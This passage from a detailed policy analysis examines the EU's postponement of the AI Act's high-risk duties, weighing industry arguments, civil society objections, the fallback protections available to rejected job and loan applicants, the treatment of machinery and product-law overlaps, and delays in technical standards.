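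Companies therefore needed more help with some duties than with others. An employer can tell applicants that software ranks them, and a vendor can put its contact details in the instructions, without a technical standard. Yet the EU postponed these duties along with the difficult ones. Delaying only the technical requirements and the checks that depend on them would have fitted the argument better. But it would have made the timetable more complicated, and some of an employer's duties, such as following the vendor's instructions, depend on the vendor complying first.

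The claim that firms lacked the means to comply is literally true for some biometric systems. Article 43 lets providers of these systems carry out their own conformity assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise an outside body, usually a notified body, must do the assessment, and many countries were late in setting up the authorities that designate notified bodies. A company could therefore have had a safe, fully documented product in August 2026 and no lawful way to launch it. Makers of most other Annex III systems did not face this obstacle because they assess their own products. Makers of Annex I products often need a notified body, but their original deadline was a year later.

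### Early preparers and fixed dates

Companies that prepared on time gain least from the delay. Suppose one vendor of CV-ranking tools finished its documentation and testing by July 2026, while a competitor did nothing. Under the old dates, the competitor would have had to do the same work before launching a new tool in August. Now it can sell one without that work until December 2027. Consumer associations and some standardisation bodies warned the Commission in 2025 that slowing down could discourage companies from investing in compliance.

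Supporters can answer that the first vendor's work is not wasted, because the same duties will apply in December 2027. If the final standards differ from its methods, the delay may even protect the vendor by giving it time to adjust before an authority can penalise it. But a vendor that has not yet spent the money is still better off, and a company that has seen one deadline move has less reason to prepare early for the next.

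Some of that early work might have been easier even if the deadlines had not been delayed. In its *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), the European AI Forum, an association of AI companies, asked for 12 to 24 more months and for early access to nearly finished standards, marked as subject to change. Early access would have given companies a better idea of what to build, at the risk of having to redo part of it.

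The fixed dates are the supporters' best answer to worries about planning. AFME backed a delay but had concerns about the form the Commission proposed, and SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) warned that uncertain timing could make the rules more complex. A bank can now set budgets, hire staff and schedule reviews of its credit models around a deadline of 2 December 2027.

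However, Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates that apply whether or not the standards are ready, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies cannot comply without them. In doing so, they accepted that companies can comply without standards if they have enough notice. The regulation is therefore easier to defend as giving companies more time to prepare than as a wait for standards they need.

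## The case that the delay leaves people unprotected

While companies use the extra time to prepare, people go on applying for jobs and loans through systems that nobody has yet had to check under the AI Act. Opponents of the delay object that these people bear the risk. More than 130 civil society organisations and trade unions warned of the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history, according to Transparency International EU's *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*. Their warning covered the whole digital package, including proposed changes to privacy law, so it does not show how much the AI Act delay alone worried them.

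In *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argue that the delay lets companies go on releasing risky systems for at least a year "without any safeguards". They point to algorithms that fired workers, a grading system that disadvantaged pupils from poorer backgrounds, and scandals in the Netherlands and Australia in which automated systems wrongly targeted thousands of people.

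The Dutch case supports the argument that existing safeguards usually come too late, which is stronger than the claim that there are none. The tax authority that wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud already had to obey data protection and equality law. Those laws mostly help people after a decision has harmed them, and only if they can find out how it was made. The high-risk duties would apply earlier, because a vendor would have to test its system and check it for bias before it was used on applicants.

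Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, that the delay gives companies an incentive to launch their riskiest systems early, because these carry the most duties and can escape them permanently if they are on the market before the new dates. He made this prediction in April 2026, and Soares gives no example of a company that brought a launch forward.

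Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also cite the view of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, that the delay obstructs the Act's bans. That is too broad, because the original bans have applied since February 2025. But one exception to them, which lets police use real-time facial recognition in certain cases, first requires a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27, which does not apply until December 2027 because of the delay.

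### What the data protection authorities wanted

The EU's data protection authorities took a more moderate position. The Commission consulted the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) on its proposal. They replied on 20 January 2026 in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*.

They accepted that some of the reasons for the delay "might be deemed at least partially objective" and were not fully under the Commission's control. They also supported simpler administration in general and welcomed EU-level regulatory sandboxes. But they were concerned about fundamental rights while AI was changing so quickly, and asked lawmakers to keep any delay as short as possible.

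They also asked whether some high-risk duties, such as those on transparency, could keep their original dates, but lawmakers postponed these with the rest. The separate transparency duties in Article 50 began on time and apply whether or not a system is high-risk, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses. But they do not entitle job applicants to know that software ranked their CVs.

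The EDPB and EDPS objected most firmly to the Commission's plan to end registration for Annex III systems that providers consider exempt from high-risk status. The public register lets customers and authorities notice doubtful exemption claims. In the press release on their opinion (EDPB and EDPS, 2026), they warned that the change would encourage providers to claim the exemption unduly to avoid public scrutiny, and they called the savings negligible.

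Lawmakers kept the registration requirement but removed the provider's summary of its reasons and the list of countries where the system is on sale. The public will therefore see which exemption a provider relies on, for example that its tool performs only a narrow procedural task, but not why the provider thinks it applies. The authorities had described public access to those reasons as one of the main benefits of the register.

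| Recommendation in the joint opinion | Final regulation |
|---|---|
| Keep registration of systems that providers consider exempt | Kept, without the provider's reasons |
| Keep companies' duty to ensure AI literacy | Replaced by a weaker duty |
| Allow sensitive data for correcting bias only where strictly necessary | Adopted |
| Examine whether a moveable deadline harms legal certainty | Fixed dates |
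| Consider the original dates for some high-risk duties | Not adopted |
| Minimise the delay | The latest dates the Commission had proposed |
| Involve data protection authorities in EU-level sandboxes | Adopted, with details left to the Commission |
| Preserve these authorities' independence and powers when they seek documents | Adopted |
| Give the EDPB observer status on the European AI Board | Not adopted |

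The authorities also doubted that a company's size reliably indicates how much harm its product can do, since a small firm's software can be used to assess as many people as a large firm's. Lawmakers still extended simplified documentation to companies just above the limit for small and medium-sized firms. The authorities got much of what they wanted on the details but very little on the dates. Their opinion was not the only influence on the details, since Parliament, for example, gave its own reasons for preferring fixed dates.

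### Objections to the process

Critics also object to how the Commission prepared the proposal. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) criticizes the Commission for skipping consultations and impact assessments. The Commission did skip the impact assessment, but it held several consultations, mostly on digital rules in general.

A more specific complaint concerns whom the Commission consulted. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory told Soares that one Commission consultation on AI policy had 11 or 12 participants, all but one of them from industry. At one of the Commission's "reality check" workshops, organisers ran an electronic poll on which provisions were "unnecessarily burdensome and costly for industry". Companies are well placed to answer that question, but polling them cannot measure what the people those provisions protect would lose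 without them.

In November 2025 the European Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several urgent proposals, including the first package to simplify sustainability rules. The finding did not concern the AI proposal, but the Commission had again prepared it without an impact assessment.

A widely quoted claim in this dispute is that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with NGOs. Soares attributes it to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, but their January analysis of the digital package does not contain it. Matching percentages appear in an open letter published by Friends of the Earth Europe (2026), which says that 40% of meetings held by Commissioners' personal advisers (their cabinets) were with companies, 29% with business associations and 16% with NGOs. Friends of the Earth Europe's *Von der Leyen follows industry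 dictated shadow roadmap* lists Corporate Europe Observatory among the letter's signatories. The 69% is therefore probably the combined share of companies and business associations in advisers' meetings on all subjects, not just AI.

Other counts differ because they cover different meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory later found that 84% of meetings with 13 Commissioners in 2025 were with business and 7.8% with civil society, according to The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026). Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access?* reports 5,813 lobby meetings since December 2024, at least a third of them on climate policy.

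Soares quotes no reply from the Commission to the 69% figure. In the proposal, the Commission defended the changes as technical and said that it had consulted widely and that respondents broadly supported simpler rules. This does not address the complaint about unequal access, though the number of meetings does not show who influenced the text.

Comparing the texts gives better evidence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that DigitalEurope, a trade association, had asked for a delay until at least 12 months after the standards were published, and for an end to registration. Meta wanted to pause the whole Act. The Commission then proposed a delay linked to support tools and an end to registration for systems that providers consider exempt. The proposal clearly overlaps with the industry's requests, but this does not prove that the companies caused the delay, because European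 governments had also asked for one. Lawmakers later rejected the link to support tools and kept registration, so the final law is further from the industry's requests than the proposal was.

### A rejected applicant in 2027

Suppose that in March 2027 a company's CV-ranking tool places an applicant 300th out of 400, and the recruiter reads only the top 20 CVs. Suppose also that a bank refuses someone a loan that month because software produced a low credit score. Neither person can yet rely on the AI Act's high-risk duties, but other EU law already applies.

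Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by computer that significantly affect them. There are exceptions, for example where the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can normally give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

Companies often argue that a human took the final decision, but the EU's Court of Justice limited that defence in the *SCHUFA* case in 2023. A bank had refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the applicant's score. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to the bank, and the bank might be unable to explain the score. Banks can still use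 such scores to decide on loans where an exception in Article 22 applies, so Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl overstate the judgment when they describe it as stopping the practice.

In a 2025 case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court held that a customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result of an automated credit check. A mobile phone operator had refused the customer a contract costing €10 a month after the check. A complex formula is not enough of an explanation, but showing how different personal data would have changed the outcome may help. An agency that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

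Both judgments concern credit, but their reasoning should also help the job applicant. No human considered the 300th CV, so the ranking effectively decided the matter. The argument would be weaker if the recruiter had read every CV and sometimes departed from the ranking. Article 22 might then not apply, even if the ranking had heavily influenced the recruiter.

Authorities do enforce these rules against employment software. In 2024 the Italian data protection authority fined a subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo €5 million, partly because its rating system automatically assigned orders and cut off workers. But individuals can find the rules hard to use. According to noyb, a privacy organisation that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl cite, companies fail to respect 90% of requests for access to personal data. YouTube took more than five years to comply with one request.

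The protection may also weaken. In a separate part of its digital package, the Commission proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception in Article 22 even if a human could have made the decision. An employer with 400 CVs could then more easily defend a fully automated selection.

The borrower has a further right under the EU's new consumer credit directive, which countries had to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess whether a consumer can repay, the consumer can ask for human intervention, a clear explanation and a review, even if the decision was not fully automated. The directive does not cover mortgages, and job applicants have no equivalent right.

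EU equality law forbids employers to discriminate based on sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age or sexual orientation. The ban includes indirect discrimination, so it applies even if nobody intended an employer's software to rank women lower. For loans, the EU directives cover only sex and racial or ethnic origin. A borrower who suspects that a bank's software penalises older people must rely on national law.

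Discrimination by hiring software is hard to prove. Applicants can shift the burden of proof to the company by presenting facts that suggest discrimination, but one rejected applicant rarely knows how the software ranked the others. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose anything could count as evidence. In *Danfoss* (1989), it required an employer to justify its opaque pay system once women had shown that they earned less on average. A similar argument could work against an opaque ranking tool, but a trade union or equality body would probably have to collect the statistics first.

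The AI Act's existing bans help only in unusual cases, because ordinary CV ranking and credit scoring are legal. An applicant could invoke the ban on reading emotions at work, although The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) notes that whether an analysis is permitted or banned often depends on the circumstances. A lender that marked someone down for social behaviour unrelated to credit could break the ban on social scoring.

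A new EU product liability directive, which countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that the directive includes duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect in some cases, such as when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. The directive compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but discrimination or a purely financial loss does not by itself create a claim, so being refused a job or loan is not enough. The Commission had also proposed a directive to help people prove claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025, and Bauer reports that no successor is planned.

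### Whether Article 86 works before December 2027

Article 86 of the AI Act would close part of the gap in the GDPR. It entitles people to a clear explanation of the role an Annex III system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. This right applies even if a human took part in the decision, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, so it would help an applicant whose recruiter read all the CVs but relied heavily on the system's ranking.

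The EU did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, but people almost certainly cannot use it yet, because no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027.

Even if an applicant persuaded a court otherwise, they would probably still lose because of Article 111(2). It exempts the operators of systems that were on the market before December 2027, including the employers that use them, and any tool used to reject someone in March 2027 would meet that condition.

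In practice, an employer also needs information from the vendor to explain a ranking, but the vendor's duty under Article 13 to supply it in the instructions for use does not apply yet. The employer's duty to tell applicants that it used a high-risk system in the decision does not apply yet either, so many would not know there was anything to ask about. Someone who wants an explanation in 2027 would do better to rely on the GDPR or, for a consumer loan, the new credit directive.

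### What is missing until then

A rejected applicant can still challenge a decision in several ways under existing law, but the delay mostly postpones work that companies would have to do before anyone complained.

| Postponed safeguard | What it would add | Nearest substitute in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before sale | The vendor checks accuracy and looks for bias before the launch | The GDPR impact assessment by the employer or bank |
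| Logging | A record of how the system operated | A request for whatever personal data the company still holds |
| Human oversight | A trained person who can override the system | Human intervention in fully automated decisions |
| Registration | A public entry for the system | None |
| Fundamental rights assessment | The bank considers in advance who might be harmed, and how | The GDPR impact assessment |

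These substitutes are weakest where the problem affects a whole group. Suppose the CV tool ranks people with career breaks too low, which puts women at a disadvantage. A human review might help one applicant who complains, but the tool would keep rejecting others. Testing before sale could reveal the pattern and let the vendor correct it for every customer. Even after December 2027, most vendors of such tools will do their own conformity assessments, so the safeguard will depend on how honestly they test and whether authorities check.

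Human oversight also requires more than a recruiter's routine approval. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Of the errors they made with AI assistance, 45.5% came from automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Reading a scan is different from reading a CV, but the result shows why the Act requires oversight staff to have training and the authority to override the system. Until that requirement applies, an employer that wants a tool with effective controls has to negotiate them with the vendor.

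The fundamental rights impact assessment would help the borrower but not usually the job applicant. Article 27 requires it from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to rank CVs is normally exempt. The Commission has published a draft template for the assessment, open for comment until 15 January 2027, and the bank will have to send its results to the market surveillance authority, as Uuk reports. The amending regulation lets the bank reuse relevant parts of its GDPR impact assessment, but the GDPR does not normally require the bank to send that assessment to an authority.

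The missing documents also make it harder for public bodies to help. Under Article 77, an equality body that suspects discrimination can ask the market surveillance authority for documents that companies keep under the AI Act. The EU did not postpone this power, but until December 2027 the vendor of a CV tool does not have to write the technical documentation or keep the logs that the equality body would want.

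## The case that the rules needed cutting, not postponing

The vendor of a CV-ranking tool will face largely the same duties in December 2027 that it would have faced in August 2026. Some critics think the EU should have removed or rewritten these duties instead of only postponing them.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues for cutting the rules in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), an essay on Verfassungsblog. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and the EU's changes "more cosmetic than real". The campaign group The Good Lobby argues that a delay does not help if the rules are too complicated to work as intended.

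### Raposo's argument

Raposo argues that the AI Act's main faults lie in its design. The Act encourages providers to rely on harmonised standards, but the same standards have to serve healthcare, policing and education, so one that works in a hospital may be almost useless in a school. Manufacturers also have to combine the Act's conformity assessment with the one required by their own product law, and few notified bodies can handle both. Raposo says a later deadline fixes neither problem, and a start-up that does not know which assessments it needs may still not know when the new deadline arrives.

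Raposo had expected more from the regulatory sandboxes. A company that joins one and follows the agreed plan in good faith is safe from fines, but it remains liable for any harm it causes and gets no tax relief or similar incentive. It is also unclear who supervises a sandbox when a product falls under several laws. The amending regulation lets the AI Office open an EU-level sandbox with priority access for smaller firms. Raposo welcomes this, at least in principle, but repeats the data protection authorities' complaint that they had no guaranteed role in the EU-level sandbox. Lawmakers gave them one in the final text.

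Raposo denies that simpler rules would sacrifice people's rights for industry's benefit. When rules are hard to apply, authorities and companies apply them inconsistently, and the companies with the most lawyers and money cope best. Raposo praises the ban on nudification apps because lawmakers identified a specific problem and fixed it.

Raposo argues more convincingly that the rules are hard to apply than that they demand too much. More time may help with unfinished standards and scarce notified bodies, and Raposo does not name a requirement in Articles 9 to 15 that the EU should delete. Raposo also objects that only a few leading developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses the computing threshold for systemic risk. But those developers are also the only ones likely to come near it, and the threshold belongs to the rules for AI models, which the EU did not postpone. Raposo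 acknowledges that lawmakers tried to reduce duplicate assessments by letting one notified body check a product under both laws, but does not discuss the larger change for machinery, which lawmakers moved to Section B of Annex I.

Critics who want simpler rules also disagree about what to cut. In *Gastkommentar*, the Austrian lawyers Anderl and Nöhrer-Resch (2026) found the simplification far too small. But they said that weakening the AI literacy duty, one of the few duties that lawmakers reduced, sent a bad signal.

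### The demand for product law alone

Manufacturers asked more specifically for an end to the overlap between the AI Act and product law. Products in Section A of Annex I have to meet both. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE argued in its *Q&A* (2026) for moving them all to Section B, where AI requirements reach manufacturers only through product law. In March 2026 it had sent lawmakers a joint letter in which 48 industry associations complained of a "double or even triple layer" of regulation (DIGITALEUROPE, 2026). Parliament adopted the demand later that month.

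DIGITALEUROPE claims that makers of industrial robots and medical devices must run two separate conformity assessments and cannot merge them. But later in the same paper, it acknowledges that Article 43(3) makes the AI Act's requirements part of the assessment under product law, and that one notified body may check both sets of requirements.

Its complaints about the content of the rules are stronger. Medical device law already requires risk management, quality management and monitoring after the sale, and the original AI Act had no mechanism for removing duties that repeated these. The Act also uses the term "substantial modification" where medical device law uses "significant change", so a software update might require a new assessment under only one of the two laws.

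DIGITALEUROPE sees a deeper conflict over risk, because the AI Act requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, while medical device law accepts risks that the clinical benefit justifies. A program that finds more tumours but raises more false alarms might then satisfy device law and fail the Act. DIGITALEUROPE probably overstates the difference, because Article 9 of the Act also allows risks to remain if the provider judges them acceptable.

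DIGITALEUROPE warned that without a change to this structure, manufacturers would face the same situation in 2027 or 2028, "merely deferred". ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, made much the same argument in *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026). It added that industrial AI systems usually sell in much smaller numbers than consumer products, so compliance costs more per unit sold.

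Governments were divided. Ten countries, including Germany, France and Poland, asked for clarity on how the Act overlaps with machinery law, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*. In April, Reuters (2026) reported from the Hanover trade fair that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz had promised to push for an exemption for industrial AI "where possible". Parliament's largest group, the centre-right EPP, shared this aim, according to heise's *Blockade in Brussels*.

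But Merz's coalition partner, the Social Democrats, urged German members of Parliament to oppose changes that would weaken the Act's framework (CADE Project, *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules*). DIGITALEUROPE had counted six countries' economy ministries as open to its idea or something similar. Two weeks later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU countries take position on AI Act changes ahead of crunch-time negotiation* that member states largely opposed moving AI rules into sector laws. The April talks broke down over this demand, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*.

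The German machine builders' association, VDMA, set a lower minimum. It wanted at least machinery in Section B and said it would rather keep the original text than accept a halfway solution.

| Who | Demand | Result in the amending regulation |
|---|---|---|
| DIGITALEUROPE, ZVEI and Parliament | Move all of Section A to Section B | Machinery only |
| VDMA | Move at least machinery; define "safety component" more narrowly | Machinery moved; definition narrowed less than VDMA wanted |
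| German government | Give sector law precedence where it overlaps with the Act | The Commission may limit duties case by case |
| Ten governments | Clarify the overlap with machinery law; set realistic deadlines | Machinery moved; later deadlines |
| Commission, in a separate proposal of December 2025 | Move medical devices to Section B | Medical devices stay in Section A |

### Machinery and the robot arm

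A factory robot may use an AI vision system to stop its arm when a person comes too close. The system is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injuries. It is also high-risk if machinery law requires an independent body to assess it, and the law requires this for safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

Under the original Act, the manufacturer would have had to meet Articles 9 to 15 directly. The Act still classifies the vision system as high-risk, but Article 2(2) exempts it from almost all the duties that normally follow. Reuters was therefore nearly right to report, in an article republished by BHRRC, that the negotiators had agreed to exclude machinery from the Act after calls from companies such as Siemens and ASML.

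The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted in a law. These must apply by 2 August 2028, the same date as the duties for other Annex I systems. They must reflect the Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy, as well as its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after the sale and incident reporting. The manufacturer will therefore probably still have to test, as part of its machinery assessment, whether the camera recognises someone who is crouching, using a wheelchair or wearing dark clothes in poor light.

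Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act. If no harmonised standards exist yet, Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and consider the latest science to avoid liability.

Lawmakers bound the Commission more tightly on machinery than on aircraft, which were already in Section B. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes the aviation provisions, which require the Commission to take the Act's requirements "into account" when it writes aviation rules. For machinery, the Commission must ensure a level of protection consistent with the Act.

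Two weaknesses remain. The regulation contains no fallback if the Commission misses the deadline, so only the existing machinery rules would then apply to the robot. The list of provisions that the Commission must reflect also omits Article 26, on deployers, so the Act would not require the factory to assign trained people to oversee the vision system or to tell workers' representatives about it, although workplace safety law still applies. The German Trade Union Confederation had warned that moving products out of Section A would remove protection from people who work alongside machines.

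### Safety components and the lift

Fewer AI systems in products will count as high-risk because the European Union also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Lawmakers specified that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks. They did not change the other half of the definition, which covers components whose failure endangers people or property.

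VDMA wanted a component to count as fulfilling a safety function only if the product could work without it, or with a normal component in its place. Lawmakers did not add this condition, but they did help makers of some connected products. AI inside a product is no longer high-risk under Article 6(1) if the product needs a third-party check only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

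The new definition is easy to apply to the robot arm but much harder to apply to a lift whose AI software only schedules maintenance. Lifts stayed in Section A, so the Act's high-risk duties will apply to AI safety components in lifts from 2 August 2028, as Legal 500 notes. Two new paragraphs of Article 6 point in opposite directions on whether the scheduling software is such a component:

- Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of things like service efficiency and performance optimisation. Scheduling maintenance looks like an example.
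- Article 6(1b) applies "notwithstanding" that exclusion, and includes any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. If the software wrongly predicts that a worn brake will last another year, someone could be hurt.

Article 6(1a) concerns what people use the software for, and Article 6(1b) concerns what happens when it fails. The second takes priority, so the provider cannot settle the matter by calling its software an efficiency tool. But the regulation does not specify how direct the danger has to be. For a bad prediction to injure a passenger, the brake would have to wear out, the technicians miss it, and the lift's other safety devices fail.

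The answer probably depends on how much the maintenance relies on the software. If technicians still inspect the brakes at fixed intervals and the software can only move an inspection earlier, the lift is as safe when the software fails as it would be without it, so Article 6(1a) should apply. If the software replaces the fixed intervals and decides when technicians inspect the brakes, Article 6(1b) is much more likely to apply. A provider that wants to avoid high-risk status therefore has a reason to choose the first design, which is also safer.

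The general definition mentions damage to property, but Article 6(1b) does not, so scheduling software whose failure could at worst burn out the lift's motor seems to fall outside the high-risk rules.

### Article 2(13) and equal protection

Manufacturers of products that stayed in Section A, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, may get relief later. Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit particular duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 if product law already gives equal or better protection and the limit does not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. The Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that specify which systems and duties the limits cover, and on what conditions.

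The Commission might, for example, decide that a medical device maker that follows the risk management rules in device law does not have to meet some of the matching requirements in Article 9. The maker would still have to examine its training data for bias under Article 10, unless device law contained an equivalent duty.

VDMA had proposed an automatic exemption from the Act wherever a more specific product law covered the same risk. Manufacturers could have used it immediately, but each would have had to judge for itself where the laws overlapped, and an authority might have disagreed. Under Article 2(13), manufacturers get a clear answer but have to wait for it. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act and can take three more. If all three institutions use all their time, manufacturers will have only six months between the final answer and the start of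 their duties.

The law firm SZA therefore expects the relationship between the Act and product law to depend largely on acts, standards and guidelines that do not exist yet. In *AI omnibus* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the change for machinery but complained that lawmakers had left out medical technology.

### Relief for firms with up to 750 staff

The original Act made some concessions to small and medium-sized companies, which in EU law have fewer than 250 staff. The amending regulation extended several of these concessions to "small mid-caps", companies that are too large for that category but have fewer than 750 staff and stay below certain financial limits. Small mid-caps may use a simplified form for their technical documentation and get priority access to the EU-level sandbox.

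Maximum fines for small mid-caps also fell. For most breaches the limit is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and small mid-caps now face the lower of the two instead of the higher. A company with 600 staff and a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to €3 million for breaching a high-risk duty, down from €15 million. The lower maximum does not apply to banned AI practices.

Lawmakers did not extend every concession to small mid-caps. The original Act offered a simplified quality management system only to companies with fewer than ten staff. It is now available to small and medium-sized companies that have no partner or linked companies, but not to small mid-caps.

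*Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, opposed extending these privileges beyond small and medium-sized companies. The data protection authorities had also doubted that a company's size is a good guide to the harm its product can do. However, the regulation simplifies the paperwork without relaxing the requirements for the product.

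### Replies to the manufacturers

The main reply is that lawmakers wrote most product law without AI in mind. Recital 37 of the amending regulation lists risks the AI Act is meant to address, including bias, unpredictable model behaviour and attacks by outsiders. TÜV AI.Lab, which belongs to the German testing industry, found that 11 of the 12 product laws it examined in Section A contained no AI-specific requirements.

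DIGITALEUROPE answers that this finding describes the laws before the change, and that the Commission would add the missing requirements. That is fair, but people's protection then depends on the Commission finishing that work. The TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, predicted a gap of five to ten years. DIGITALEUROPE considered that estimate far too long, because the Commission can adopt delegated acts faster than Parliament and the Council can pass new laws. The machinery deadline of August 2028 will test both predictions.

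Both sides have money at stake. Certification companies earn fees from assessments, and DIGITALEUROPE's members pay them.

The regulation does not settle the disagreement. Recital 37 states that the Act complements product laws "without duplicating them", yet recital 42 justifies moving machinery on the grounds that the two sets of rules "might lead to overlaps".

Another objection is that exceptions for individual sectors could split the law. The German testing association TÜV-Verband, together with AlgorithmWatch, DEKRA and others, asked politicians to keep one law for all sectors and explain any overlaps in guidelines. From August 2028, a company that sells the same person-detecting camera for robot arms and lift doors will have to follow machinery law for the robot arms and the AI Act for the lift doors. The difference will be small if the Commission copies the AI Act's requirements faithfully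 into machinery law, but two groups of authorities could still interpret them differently.

DIGITALEUROPE replies that cars and aircraft have always been in Section B, and that nobody considers the Act fragmented because of them. But the EU has not fully built the Act's requirements into those sectors' laws, so neither sector yet shows whether the approach works.

Moving the AI Act's duties into product law would not ease them for a CV-ranking tool, because no product safety law covers it. For Annex III systems like this one, the case for cuts depends on Raposo's more general claim that the duties are excessive. The manufacturers' evidence about overlapping product rules does not support that claim.

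### Demands for further cuts

Many companies remain dissatisfied with the EU's wider effort to simplify its laws. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that Politico spoke to 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, and a common complaint was that an institution built to write laws is bad at removing them. Martynas Barysas of BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, said the effort was "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks.

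On 30 November 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen received a blueprint for industrial AI that names simpler regulation as one of the conditions for success. The Commission had brought it forward from March 2027 because AI was developing so quickly, according to IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026). The same day, Bitkom (2026) welcomed the EU's draft strategy for industrial AI and called for concrete action.

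The next opportunity for cuts is the Commission's "digital fitness check", a review of the combined effect of the EU's digital laws. According to the Jacques Delors Centre, the Commission plans to adopt it in the first quarter of 2027, at least eight months before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

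## Whether standards and authorities will be ready by the new dates

The EU postponed the high-risk duties mainly because standards, guidelines and national authorities were late. With a year left before the duties for Annex III systems begin, companies have only one finished standard to use, and the Commission's guidelines on what counts as high-risk are still a draft. If the rest is not ready during 2027, companies will have the same reason to ask for another delay as they had in 2025.

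### How the standards fell behind

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023 and gave them until April 2025. The EU did not publish the Act until July 2024, so the drafters spent more than a year on standards for a proposal that lawmakers were still changing. In September 2024 the two organisations reported significant delays, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). That decision replaced the first request, partly to match the final text of the Act, and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks later. The European Parliament's research service notes that CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines.

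Some accounts give the second deadline as August 2026, which contradicts the text of the request. That date appears in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides the standards bodies prepared for national governments. It was more realistic, though, since the same slides projected the first standards for the second half of 2026.

The slides attribute the slow progress to the difficulty of the subject, the time needed for consensus among participants from more than 20 countries, and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard. At the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, which had about 200 registered participants, Commission officials linked the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's bulletin on the committee's work, *Artificial Intelligence standardisation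 Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

Meeting the Commission's own demands also took time. It wants standards to have objectively verifiable criteria wherever possible, but these are hard to write for a phrase like "sufficiently representative". The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, two months before the first deadline, and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together. Later that year it asked for so many improvements to the cybersecurity draft that the drafting team rewrote it.

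The Commission also ruled out relying on ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management systems, because it found that the standard's concept of risk and overall objective differed too much from the Act's. CEN and CENELEC may still adopt it as a European standard, but certification to it will not give a company a presumption of conformity. Companies seeking that presumption had to wait for a new standard on quality management.

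### The decision to skip a vote

National standards bodies normally vote on a European standard twice, first on the draft at the end of a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment, and then on the revised text. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed to drop the second vote, called the formal vote, for AI Act standards that pass the enquiry. They also asked the AI committee to set up a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*.

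According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. If a draft passes its enquiry and skips the formal vote, the committee addresses the comments only in the next version. A vendor might therefore build its data checks around a flawed test for representativeness and have to change them when the test is corrected. CEN and CENELEC answer that the measure is exceptional and temporary, and that the working groups and the public can still comment on every draft.

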